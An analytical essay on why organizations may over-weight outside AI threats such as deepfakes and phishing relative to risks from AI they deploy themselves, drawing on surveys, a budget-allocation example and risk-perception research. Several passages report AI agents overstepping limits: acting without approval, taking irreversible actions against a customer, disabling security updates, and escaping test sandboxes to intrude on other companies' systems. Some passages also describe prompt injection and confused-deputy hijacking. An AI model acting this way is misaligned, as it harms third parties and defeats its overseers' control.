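# Why organizations misallocate attention between outside AI threats and the AI they deploy themselves

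## Outside threats, self-deployed risk and what misallocation means

Artificial intelligence (AI) puts organizations at risk in two ways. Outsiders can use it to write convincing phishing emails, imitate an executive's voice or search a network for vulnerabilities. The AI systems that organizations run themselves can also leak data, take wrong actions or fall under someone else's control. Some security specialists think leaders give too much attention and money to the outside threats and too little to the risks from their own AI.

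The managers of an imaginary insurer have read about deepfake fraud, in which criminals use AI to fake a real person's face or voice. They train the finance staff to call back any executive who asks for an urgent payment on video, and they buy detection software. In the same quarter, the customer-service department switches on an AI agent, a system that can take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. The agent can open every customer's file because working out narrower permissions would have taken a week, and nobody reads its logs. The insurer has created a new AI risk while preparing for another, but it's not clear that its priorities are wrong, since deepfake fraud might well be the larger danger.

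*The AI Risk Shift*, an article by Rowe for a security-testing firm, argues that discussion centers on AI-assisted attackers because they fit the methods security teams already use, such as patching faster and strengthening the boundary. Yet a well-defended boundary is hard to break through, and an internal agent with too many permissions may offer an easier way in. Rowe therefore wants "at least some" of the conversation about budgets to move inward. Consultants at Deloitte likewise judge that deepfakes persist but that many of the most pressing AI risks start inside the organization. Both firms sell help with the problem they describe, and neither measures how organizations divide their effort now. The claim still needs testing, which first requires defining its terms.

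### Which side of the line

An external AI threat is harm to an organization from outsiders who use AI, such as AI-written phishing, deepfake fraud or automated hacking. Self-deployed AI risk is harm to the organization or to others from AI systems that the organization runs, tests or lets its staff use.

Self-deployed risk includes harm to others. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not undo. There was no attack, and the person harmed was a stranger. A company whose agent treated people this way would carry a self-deployed risk even if it lost no money. The harm can also stay inside the company. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Agent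 Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, an agent at Meta gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval, and employees had unauthorized access to sensitive company and user data for about two hours.

Outside threats and self-deployed risk both have broader meanings for an AI laboratory, a company that develops advanced AI models. Its outside threats include thieves who want its models, as at any firm with valuable secrets, and people who misuse its products, such as a fraudster who uses its chatbot to write phishing emails, although most of the harm from misuse affects third parties. Its self-deployed risk comes from internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. They argue that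 the most advanced systems will exist first inside their developers. If so, a laboratory faces the hazards of a new model before anyone else does, and outsiders have little information for judging how well it handles them.

The US standards agency NIST makes much the same distinction for ordinary firms. Its slides on draft guidance about AI and cybersecurity separate "Securing AI in the enterprise" from "Protecting the enterprise from AI", and add the use of AI for defense as a third area. NIST's announcement of the draft shows the three areas as overlapping circles, and many real cases do fall into more than one. A workable test for those cases is who deployed the AI system and on whose authority it acts.

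The most important hard case is an outsider who manipulates the company's own agent. In prompt injection, attackers exploit a weakness of large language models, the kind of AI behind most agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted content in one stream of text. An attacker can therefore hide a command in an email or a PDF, and an agent that reads the document may carry out the command. Attackers can also use the agent's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, describes a scenario in which a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took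 the actions. Security people call this a "confused deputy".

This belongs with self-deployed risk because the company deployed the agent and granted the permissions it uses to do damage. The attacker may use no AI at all, and the company can apply the most direct remedy itself by cutting those permissions. This classification affects the whole debate, since nearly all of Rowe's examples involve an attacker. Someone who sorted risks by where the attacker is would count those examples as outside threats, and much of the alleged neglect would disappear through relabelling. The remaining cases would be failures that need no attacker, such as the agencies' example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

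Shadow AI, the tools that staff use without the organization's approval or knowledge, also counts as self-deployed, though it fits a little awkwardly because the organization may not know the tools are in use. It belongs there because an employee who pastes a client list into an unapproved chatbot is using access that the employer gave, and the employer can look for such tools, forbid them or offer a better one. Deloitte's consultants compare the problem to the older problem of unapproved software, for which companies already monitor their networks and write policies.

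A supplier's AI feature, such as an assistant the supplier adds to a company's sales software, is self-deployed if it works on the company's data with access that the company allowed, whoever wrote the code. NIST's draft supports this reading, since its "AI systems" include applications that merely incorporate AI, according to the National Law Review's summary. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio goes further, saying in an interview for *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) that regulators and courts have been consistent that "the organization that switched it on owns what it does." But if the supplier runs an AI system in its own offices, for its own purposes, and that system harms a customer, it is an external threat to the customer.

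A laboratory that tests an unreleased model is running its own AI, so the risk is self-deployed even though no customer has used the model. The same event can be classified differently for different organizations. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The risk was self-deployed for OpenAI and external for Hugging Face.

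Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) describes a similar but smaller case from the autumn. The software company WorkOS traced a bulk retrieval of records from an internal sales tool to an AI agent built for security testing. A researcher then told the company that the agent had escaped a test environment and was never meant to touch its systems. The agent was an outside threat to WorkOS, though not a malicious one, and a self-deployed risk for the researcher, even though the harm fell on WorkOS. WorkOS also listed four gaps in its own security that had let the agent in, so good ordinary defenses would have helped under either classification.

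### Worry, attention, spending and working controls

Even with the line settled, "organizations neglect their own AI" can mean several things. It can refer to worry (how much harm people expect), attention (the time, discussion and analysis that decision-makers give a risk), money, or working controls (measures that actually limit harm, such as an enforced rule about which records an agent can open). These frequently diverge, and writers on the subject often treat evidence about one as proof about another.

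A survey by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, appears to show that companies spend too little on a risk they expect to face. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs questioned 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026, and 97% expected a material security or fraud incident driven by an AI agent within twelve months. On average, 6% of security budgets went to AI-agent risk.

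The 97% and the 6% are not comparable, though. The 97% is the share of people who expect at least one incident, and it doesn't measure how much they expect to lose. A firm could be certain of a small loss and right to spend little on it. An "AI-agent-driven" incident could also come from an outside agent, like those that arrive at a company's website in the opening of Stojan's article. The 6% may be too low, because security spending is seldom recorded under a single heading. The six agencies advise organizations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks and not as a separate discipline. A firm that followed this advice would pay for its agents' logins and logs out of ordinary budget lines, and would then report a low figure for "AI-agent risk".

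Firms can also be more confident in their controls than their practices justify. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but 33% applied least privilege, the practice of giving a system only the access its task requires. This is closer to evidence of neglect because it concerns what firms do. Cequence Security, which commissioned the survey and sells agent security, describes the other two-thirds as running on broad standing permissions that they review "periodically, rarely, or never". That group combines very different habits, which somewhat weakens the evidence.

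Zorz reports a similar gap. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems reach data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both answers can be true, because knowing which systems an agent touches is easier than keeping a full record of what it does there. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice.

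Nandakumara says people skip the control they believe in because it is hard to decide in advance what a new agent should be allowed to access, and because nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made the agent useful. Illumio has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. It suggests that the scarce resource may be managers' patience rather than money. Budgets could then be a misleading measure of attention, since a company could double its spending on AI security and leave its agents' permissions unchanged.

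None of the three surveys measured attention, which is the subject of Rowe's complaint. Measuring it would require evidence such as board agendas, minutes or hours. The results above also include no matching figure for outside threats. Firms with loose permissions for their agents may have equally loose defenses against deepfakes, in which case they have a general security problem and no particular skew between the two kinds of risk.

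### When a split of effort is a misallocation

An organization misallocates effort when moving some of it from one risk to another would lower total expected loss. Expected loss is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible harms. Suppose the last dollar spent on outside threats averts 50 cents of loss and the last dollar spent on risks from the firm's own AI averts $2. Moving a dollar from the first to the second then averts another $1.50 of loss. The firm can keep reducing its expected loss this way until the last dollar spent on each risk averts the same amount. The same reasoning applies to how a board divides its time.

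Suppose a firm has $5m to spend on protection. Without any protection, it expects to lose $20m a year to outside threats that use AI and $8m to its own AI. Spending z million dollars on either risk cuts the expected loss from L to L/(1+z), so the first million halves the loss and each further million reduces it by less. This curve is a simple case of one that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb used in their model of security investment.

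At spending z, the next dollar averts L/(1+z)² dollars of loss. Setting this equal for the two risks gives 20/(1+x)² = 8/(1+y)², where x is the spending on outside threats and y the spending on the firm's own AI. So 1+x = √(20/8)(1+y) ≈ 1.58(1+y). Since x and y add up to 5, x is about 3.3 and y about 1.7. The table compares this split with other ways of spending the same money.

| Outside threats / own AI ($m) | Loss left, outside ($m) | Loss left, own AI ($m) | Total loss left ($m) | Next dollar on outside threats averts | Next dollar on own AI averts |
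|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 / 0.0 | 3.33 | 8.00 | 11.33 | $0.56 | $8.00 |
| 4.5 / 0.5 | 3.64 | 5.33 | 8.97 | $0.66 | $3.56 |
| 3.3 / 1.7 | 4.66 | 2.95 | 7.61 | $1.09 | $1.09 |
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 5.71 | 2.29 | 8.00 | $1.63 | $0.65 |

The best split gives outside threats about two-thirds of the money and leaves $7.6m of expected loss. A firm can therefore spend more on outside threats without misallocating its money, and in this example an even split would add about $0.4m to the expected loss. Spending $4.5m on outside threats and $0.5m on the firm's own AI is a misallocation. It leaves $9.0m of expected loss, and the next dollar spent on the firm's own AI would avert more than five times as much loss as the next dollar spent on outside threats.

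The split alone doesn't show that the firm misallocated its money. If the untreated loss from its own AI had been about $1.5m instead of $8m, a split of $4.5m and $0.5m would have been right. Whether a split is right depends on how large the losses are and how fast spending reduces them, and organizations know little about either for AI agents. Incident counts are of limited help. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a figure that bears on how often agents stray, but not on what those incidents cost.

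The example also treats the two risks as separate, although better logging or stricter logins protect against both, and more capable attackers raise the loss from a badly secured agent. It assumes, too, that spending reduces losses at the same rate for both risks. Removing an agent's unused permissions might cost almost no money and take little effort, yet reduce the loss sharply. A low budget for the firm's own AI could then be sensible, provided that somebody has done this work.

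The best split also depends on whose losses L includes. Suppose half of the $8m falls on customers who never claim it back. A firm that counts only its own losses will use $4m and put about $1.2m into its own AI instead of $1.7m. That split is optimal for the firm's own losses but not for the total that includes its customers' losses.

Three things might push an organization towards a split like $4.5m and $0.5m. The first is vividness. A threat with a villain, a victim and news coverage comes to mind easily, so leaders overrate it compared with the duller failures of their own software. The second is organizational structure, since security departments exist to keep attackers out, while responsibility for the company's own AI is spread among the people who bought it. The third is incentives, because managers gain from deploying AI quickly and seldom bear the consequences of the harm it does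 later. Those who deny the misallocation argue that outside attackers cause most of the loss, so most of the effort should go towards stopping them.

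## The view that vivid outside threats distort judgement

Leaders seldom have loss figures for AI, so they have to judge its dangers by other signs, which may include how easily an example comes to mind, whether they like the technology, whether they chose it and whether somebody meant harm. According to the psychological explanation, these signs lead them to overestimate the danger from attackers and underestimate the danger from their own company's AI. Psychologists have studied each sign, mostly with hazards such as tornadoes and nuclear power, and some of the famous findings have held up better than others.

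### What comes to mind

The availability heuristic means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works because common things are easier to remember, but fame or drama can also make an example memorable. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, showed this with a recorded list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, who wrote down the names they could remember, recalled about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others. In another of their studies, most people thought that letters such as K and R come first in a word more often than third. The opposite is true, but words that begin with these letters are easier to think of.

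Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for the same error in judgements about real dangers. They showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they regarded as some of the best-informed citizens in town, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Most students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many. People generally chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other. Warning them about the biases did not enable them to correct their answers.

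Newspaper coverage may be one reason people misjudge causes of death. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which Combs and Slovic examined two newspapers from opposite coasts of the United States, using alternate months over a year. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates closely followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 between estimated and reported deaths for the two papers after the researchers allowed for true death rates. Slovic and colleagues warned that the influence could also run the other way, because editors print what readers already care about.

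News coverage is still out of proportion to what kills people. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with articles about those causes from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage.

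If leaders judge AI in the same way, deepfake fraud will more easily hold their attention because it involves a criminal, a deceived employee and a sum of money. The agent that disables security updates to keep a system running, an example from the six agencies' guidance, has none of these. It may also be hard to imagine beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge an event without precedent by trying to invent a story that leads to it, and think it unlikely if no reasonable story occurs to them. People favor simple stories in which few things change at once, such as a criminal faking the boss's voice. It takes much longer to think up a failure in which an agent keeps the permissions from an old task, a supplier changes one of its tools and nobody reads the logs.

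People can also overlook a danger because nobody wrote it down. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, students looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. The last category covered all other problems, and students who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures there. Another group's diagram left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Based on the first group's estimates, this group should have put about 47% of failures under "other", but they put only about twice the first group's 8% there. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as bad at allowing for the missing causes.

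A company's risk register resembles that diagram. If it lists phishing, ransomware and deepfakes but omits the company's own agents, experienced staff may not notice how much is missing. This effect seems to merit more attention than the headline version of the argument, because it occurred among professionals and doesn't depend on news coverage.

*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) casts serious doubt on the claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death relative to quiet ones. The 1978 team never tested statistically whether people misjudged the two kinds of causes differently. Pachur looked for later studies that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes, and found two, one from Germany and one from Switzerland. He then ranked the causes by actual deaths, by coverage and by people's estimates. On a list of 41 causes, his combined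 result equates to the media ranking dramatic causes about ten places too high relative to quiet ones, and people ranking them about one place too high. The data on people's estimates fitted "no difference" about seven times better than "some difference". Only the original American study showed the bias.

The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates in all three studies. Pachur concludes that people may discount examples they know only from the media. If so, headlines can give people examples to recall without inflating their probability estimates.

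Two weaker versions of the claim could still be true. The first, which Pachur leaves open, is that news coverage affects how concerned people are and what they put on the agenda. A board's agenda has more to do with its attention than its estimates of frequency do. Our World in Data cites an American survey in which 33% of people who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, against 10% of those who rarely did, though worried people may also seek out more crime news. The second version is that the distortion comes from executives' acquaintances instead of the news. A CISO, the executive responsible for security, hears about incidents from other CISOs, who are presumably less embarrassed to say that criminals attacked their company than that its own AI assistant leaked the salary file. Leaders could then have a skewed sample of incidents even if they ignored the news.

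### Dread and the unknown

People judge a hazard by more than how often it kills. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) brought together a decade of studies in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable they are. Many of the ratings are correlated, and two groups of qualities account for much of the variation. High-dread hazards seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and often fatal, and people feel exposed to them against their will. Unknown hazards are new and hard to observe, their harm may be delayed, and scientists understand them poorly.

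Lay people's judgements of risk were more closely related to dread than to the unknown. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Nuclear power scored very high on both factors. When asked to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, students and League members put nuclear power first, while experts in risk assessment put it twentieth. The experts' rankings matched annual deaths much more closely.

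An AI-assisted attack arouses some of this dread because the company did not agree to it, cannot control the attacker and may picture a single breach that ruins the business. An assistant that summarizes meetings arouses very little. But it should score high on the unknown, because it is new, nobody can watch its reasoning directly and its mistakes may stay hidden for months. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, people are more afraid of a risk that is hard to understand, especially an invisible one, and a lack of answers makes new technologies frightening.

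Some of the research that predicts fear of attackers also predicts fear of a company's own AI, which is a problem for the psychological explanation. The prediction is even stronger at an AI laboratory, where an unreleased model that might escape its test environment is new and poorly understood, and might also seem uncontrollable. The psychological explanation can't account for leaders worrying too little about such a model unless something cancels this fear.

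### A technology people like

Enthusiasm for a technology might distort judgement of its risks. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued that risks and benefits tend to go together in the world, because societies seldom tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to see more useful things as less risky, so X-rays seem useful and safe while food additives seem useless and dangerous. The affect heuristic would explain this, since it holds that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one overall feeling about it.

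In the first of two experiments, 54 Australian students rated 23 activities and technologies for risk and benefit. About half had to make each rating within 5.2 seconds. If feeling is quicker than analysis, people in a hurry should rely more on feeling, which should strengthen the inverse relationship between the two ratings. The average correlation across the items was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, as the theory predicts.

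The second experiment is closer to a sales presentation. More than 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and then rated them again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text gave no information about benefits. Students who read that a technology had high benefits likewise judged it less risky than before.

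These are averages, and individual students were much less predictable. The texts produced the intended change in only half of the trials. Within that half, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. Still, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the effect in two studies designed to have enough participants to detect it. The one clear exception was that learning of a low benefit did not raise judged risk. This exception hardly matters for companies buying AI, because they expect its benefit to be high.

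The heuristic would mislead people badly about AI agents. Being able to open every customer's file makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous than one that must keep asking for access. If the theory is right, a manager who has just watched such an agent clear a week's backlog should think it safer. A deepfake offers its target no benefit that could make it seem less dangerous. But a leader who dislikes AI should overrate the danger of the company's own systems, so the heuristic predicts neglect only where enthusiasm is common.

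### Choosing the risk and feeling in control

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities it chooses, such as skiing, as from hazards that others impose on it for a similar benefit. Starr inferred these preferences from what society tolerated, which assumes people knew the risks and could have chosen otherwise. The risks people choose also tend to be familiar and controllable, so choice itself may explain only part of the gap.

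A company chooses its AI but not its attackers, so Starr's finding predicts that it will tolerate more risk from the AI. But not everyone affected by the AI chose it. The head of customer service may have chosen the agent, while the CISO learned about it a month later and the customers never heard of it. For the CISO and the customers, the risk is involuntary. If voluntariness matters, the buyer of a system should be calmer about it than the people who have to secure it, and the employees who use shadow AI should be the least worried about it.

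Choosing can also make people feel that they control an outcome. The psychologist Ellen Langer demonstrated this illusion of control in 1975 in a study of office workers who bought $1 lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When the seller later asked how much they would sell it for, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

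A company that adopts an agent makes many such choices. It picks the supplier, writes the instructions and sets up a dashboard, and each choice may make its managers feel more in control, whether or not it limits what the agent can do. Experience adds to this feeling. Slovic and colleagues observe that bad drivers make trip after trip without an accident, which persuades them that they are skilled. An agent with far too many permissions can also work for months without an incident. The survey of security leaders who trusted their agents' permissions but mostly didn't apply least privilege fits this account, although a survey can't show that a feeling of control caused their confidence.

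Companies do have some real control over their own AI agents. A company can revoke its agent's permissions the same day, which it can't do to a criminal gang. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) found that people overestimate their control when they have little of it but underestimate it when they have a lot. A leader with a lot of control over an agent could therefore misallocate attention without being complacent, by neglecting an easy fix because it seems unlikely to help.

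### Enemies and traitors

How people react to a harm depends partly on whether someone intended it. Ames and Fiske (2013) had people read about an incident and then add up its costs from a list of figures. Those who thought the harm was deliberate gave a total nearly twice as high as those who thought it was unintentional, although both groups saw the same figures. A fraudster who fakes an executive's face plainly intends harm, but when an AI assistant gives an employee the wrong file, usually no one does. People may therefore remember the fraud as the larger loss even when the two cost the same.

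People react more harshly to harm from something that was supposed to protect them than to an ordinary accident. Koehler and Gershoff (2003) studied this reaction, known as betrayal aversion. In one example, one car's airbag leaves a 2% chance of death in a serious crash. Another car's airbag leaves a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the airbag itself kills the driver. The second car is much safer, with a total risk of 1.01%, but most people chose the first. When the extra 0.01% risk came from something other than the airbag, most people chose the safer car. People also assigned heavier punishments for a crime when the offender had a duty to prevent it.

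A security agent that attacks the network it guards would be a betrayal in this sense. So would a laboratory's model that breaks out of a safety test, at least to people who trusted the laboratory to contain it. If leaders are averse to betrayal, they should be warier of such systems than the expected loss justifies, which is the opposite of neglect. But this applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because most company AI writes text or handles orders, and nobody relies on it for protection. Koehler and Gershoff also told their participants that the airbag might kill them, whereas betrayal aversion can't affect leaders who have never considered that their own agent could harm them.

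### The argument in steps

The psychological explanation can now take a more exact form:

1. Outside attacks that use AI have villains, victims and headlines, and most failures of a company's own AI do not.
2. Leaders chose their company's AI, like its benefits and feel that they control it.
3. People overrate risks that are vivid, hostile and imposed on them, and underrate risks that they chose, like and feel able to control.
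4. Leaders judge risks in this way too, including when they decide in groups.
5. So leaders underrate the risk from their own AI compared with the risk from outsiders.

The claim about headlines is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing the number of stories about AI threats with the size of the losses, as Combs and Slovic did for causes of death. The claim also may not stay true. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a victim and an intruder, and the intruder was OpenAI's own models. As incidents like this accumulate, a company's own AI stops seeming less vivid than outside threats.

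Vividness doesn't always make people overrate an enemy. Tversky and Kahneman described a "fallacy of initiative", the tendency to credit an opponent with less imagination than oneself. Chess players know their own plans but have to work to imagine their opponent's, which may be why mediocre players discover new possibilities when they switch sides. The same paper cites a study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to think it wasn't worth preparing for losses greater than those from their worst recent flood. Similarly, a company that has read about deepfake calls might train everyone to recognize them. It could still underestimate outside threats, despite focusing on them, because it underrates whatever attackers invent next.

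Leaders differ in whether they like and control their AI, as the case of the CISO suggests. The explanation best fits the executive who sponsored a system and has shown it to the board, and is a poor fit for the people who inherited responsibility for securing it. If those people have a strong voice in setting priorities, their worry could offset the sponsor's enthusiasm.

The general claim about judgement is the hardest to assess because the evidence differs from cue to cue. The effect of benefits on judged risk has been fairly robust, while the link between media coverage and estimated frequency looks weak. Two other cues, unfamiliarity and betrayal, can make an organization's own AI seem riskier, especially the systems that most worry safety researchers. The studies show whether each cue alone raises or lowers judged risk, but not how the cues combine when a system is liked, chosen, poorly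 understood and capable of betrayal. Without that evidence, the theory can't predict whether leaders will be too relaxed or too frightened. A defender can reply that dread mattered more than unfamiliarity in lay people's ratings, and that ordinary office software arouses little dread. That reply is reasonable for an insurer using a customer-service agent, but weaker for an AI laboratory.

Most participants in these experiments were students or other lay people who answered questions alone, about hazards they had no duty to manage, and with nothing at stake. The results may not apply to executives, who have staff, auditors and incident reports. In *Perception of risk*, members of a business and professional club ranked nuclear power eighth, while students ranked it first and experts twentieth. This might suggest that some kinds of experience moderate dread, although the club members were not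 specialists in nuclear safety. The mechanics who overlooked the missing parts of a diagram are evidence that experience does not always help. Expertise seems to help most when people have good statistics to consult, as the risk experts did with annual deaths, but such statistics barely exist for losses from AI agents. Studies of security professionals test the effect of expertise more directly than a comparison with mechanics does.

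Groups don't reliably correct individual errors, although one sceptical director may ask what the agent is allowed to do. Stasser and Titus (1985) had small groups choose among candidates for student president after giving some facts to every member and other facts to only one. The discussions favored the facts that everyone already had, and groups often missed the best candidate. Every director knows about a deepfake fraud in the news, but the engineer who set the agent's permissions may be the only person who knows them, and may not be in the room. So a board could spend an hour on deepfakes even if no single director overrated them. This explanation doesn't assume that leaders share the biases of the students in the other experiments, so applying it to boards requires less extrapolation.

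Even if all of this is right, the size of the error is uncertain. A shift of about one point on a ten-point scale, as in the experiment on nuclear power, might not change a decision. In the example of the firm with $5m to spend, a modest misjudgement of the losses would have moved some money but done little harm. To produce a split as poor as $4.5m and $0.5m, the biases would have to be large or leaders would have to rely on them almost entirely. Misjudging a risk also doesn't always mean neglecting it, since a leader may underrate the risk from an agent and still spend time on it because a regulator asks. Whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another, as the idea of a "finite pool of worry" suggests, is a separate question.

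### What a vivid failure should change

The psychological explanation makes one prediction that its rivals do not. If leaders neglect their own AI because its failures are dull, a vivid failure should shift their attention towards its risks within days or weeks, even if the expected loss has hardly changed. The failure would have to harm someone people can picture, in a way they can retell.

*Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, set out to explain why events that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large social and economic effects. *Perception of risk* adds that an accident can act as a signal. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology may cause much more lasting alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people think they understand trains, while the small accident may seem to warn of worse to come. AI agents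 are unfamiliar, so even their minor accidents should attract a lot of attention. Merely discussing what might go wrong may also cause alarm. According to Slovic and colleagues, leading researchers in recombinant DNA soon regretted telling the public about remote risks of contamination, because the debate treated hypothetical dangers as if they were real.

Other explanations predict different shifts in attention after the incident. If job descriptions and budgets set priorities, attention should shift slowly, as companies reassign responsibilities and plan the next year's spending. If companies already divide their attention well, it should shift only as far as the incident changes their estimate of the loss.

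That last possibility makes the test harder, because an accident is also evidence about the risk. Suppose that firms like one's own have had ten serious agent failures in 1,000 firm-years, a rate of 1%. One more failure in the next 100 firm-years makes eleven in 1,100, which is still 1%. A company that doubled its attention after that failure would be reacting to the story. But suppose the estimate rested on a single failure in 100 firm-years, and the next one came after only ten more. The rate would then be two in 110, or about 1.8%, and a company would have good reason to give the risk more attention. AI agents are new, so their record looks more like the second case, and a quick reaction to an early incident may be sensible.

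A better test would compare a dramatic event with a more informative one. An audit might find that agents at one company in five can delete customer records without approval. In the same month, an agent at a single company might delete a well-known singer's medical records. The audit would be much better evidence of the expected loss. If the psychological explanation is right, boards will meet about the singer's records rather than the audit. If Pachur's finding about personal acquaintances carries over to executives, a small failure at a company whose CISO they know should influence them more than a larger one they have only read about.

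Changes in attention over time can also help test this view. Slovic and colleagues note that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. If attention follows vividness, it should also rise sharply after an AI incident and decline over the following months, even if the company has not changed the agent's permissions.

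## The view that roles, budgets and incentives set priorities

A company can neglect its own AI even if none of its leaders misjudges a risk or is preoccupied with deepfakes. At the imaginary insurer, the head of customer service is responsible for how fast the department replies to customers, and the agent speeds up those replies. The CISO is responsible for keeping criminals out. The finance director approved the agent because it would save wages. The structural explanation is that all three may be good at their jobs, but nobody has the job of finding out which files the agent can open. The incentive explanation is that one of them may know which files it can open and have reasons to keep quiet.

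### What reaches the people who decide

*Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) presents an influential theory of how companies direct their leaders' attention. It builds on Herbert Simon's 1947 argument that people can weigh only a few consequences and alternatives at a time, so an organization shapes decisions by steering what its decision-makers notice. In Ocasio's model, leaders act on the few issues and answers that have their attention. An issue is a problem, threat or opportunity, and an answer is a project, routine or procedure the company could use in response. What leaders notice depends on their situation, and the company's rules, resources and relationships determine who meets which issues in which situation.

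Ocasio supports the claim about situations with field experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and less still where a single piece of litter lay on the ground. They also littered less after watching someone else drop litter in a clean place. Ocasio's reading is that the litterer reminded them of the rule against littering, since simple copying would have led them to litter more. The experiments did not study decisions in organizations, but they show that a small change in the surroundings can alter which consideration people act on.

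In a company, the surroundings are mostly meetings, reports and budget requests, which Ocasio calls channels. A committee that meets at a factory will notice production problems more readily than one that meets at headquarters, and its agenda sets how long it spends on each item. The insurer's monthly security report might have lines for blocked phishing emails, unpatched machines and staff who failed the deepfake drill, but none for permissions that the agent holds and never uses, because the report predates the agent.

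Ocasio adds that companies tend to value answers that their existing resources can supply. A security department can meet AI-written phishing with the filters and training it already runs, so the issue already has a budget and a team. This gives some theoretical support to Rowe's suggestion that discussion centers on attackers because they suit familiar methods. No existing team or budget covers the question of what an agent should be allowed to do. Answering it requires knowing both how to restrict access and what the agent needs for its work, and that knowledge is split between security and customer-service staff.

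The theory's obvious weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Ocasio himself offers it as a set of concepts and mechanisms, not a full theory of how firms behave. At a company where the CISO must sign off every agent, it would predict close attention to the company's own AI. So explaining neglect also requires an assumption about how companies have assigned responsibility for their agents, and that will vary between companies. Ocasio also counts incentives among the structures that direct attention, but it's more useful to separate them here. Structure determines who hears of a risk and whose job it is, and incentives are what those people gain or lose by acting on it.

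### Threats in one meeting, opportunities in another

In 1987 the management researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson proposed that decision-makers sort issues into threats and opportunities and respond differently to each. Drawing on their work, Managing Research Library's *threat perception* describes a threat as something negative, likely to bring loss and largely outside one's control. An opportunity is roughly the reverse. AI-assisted hacking fits the definition of a threat very well. An AI agent looks like an opportunity because it usually reaches the board as a proposal with a supplier, a start date and estimated savings.

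The two issues may also reach directors by different routes. The CISO briefs the risk committee about attackers, while the agent appears in the strategy paper or the budget. The same directors might read both documents on the same day without comparing them, because one is about preventing a loss and the other about securing a gain. Neither document covers whether the next $100,000 should go on detecting deepfakes or on narrowing the agent's permissions.

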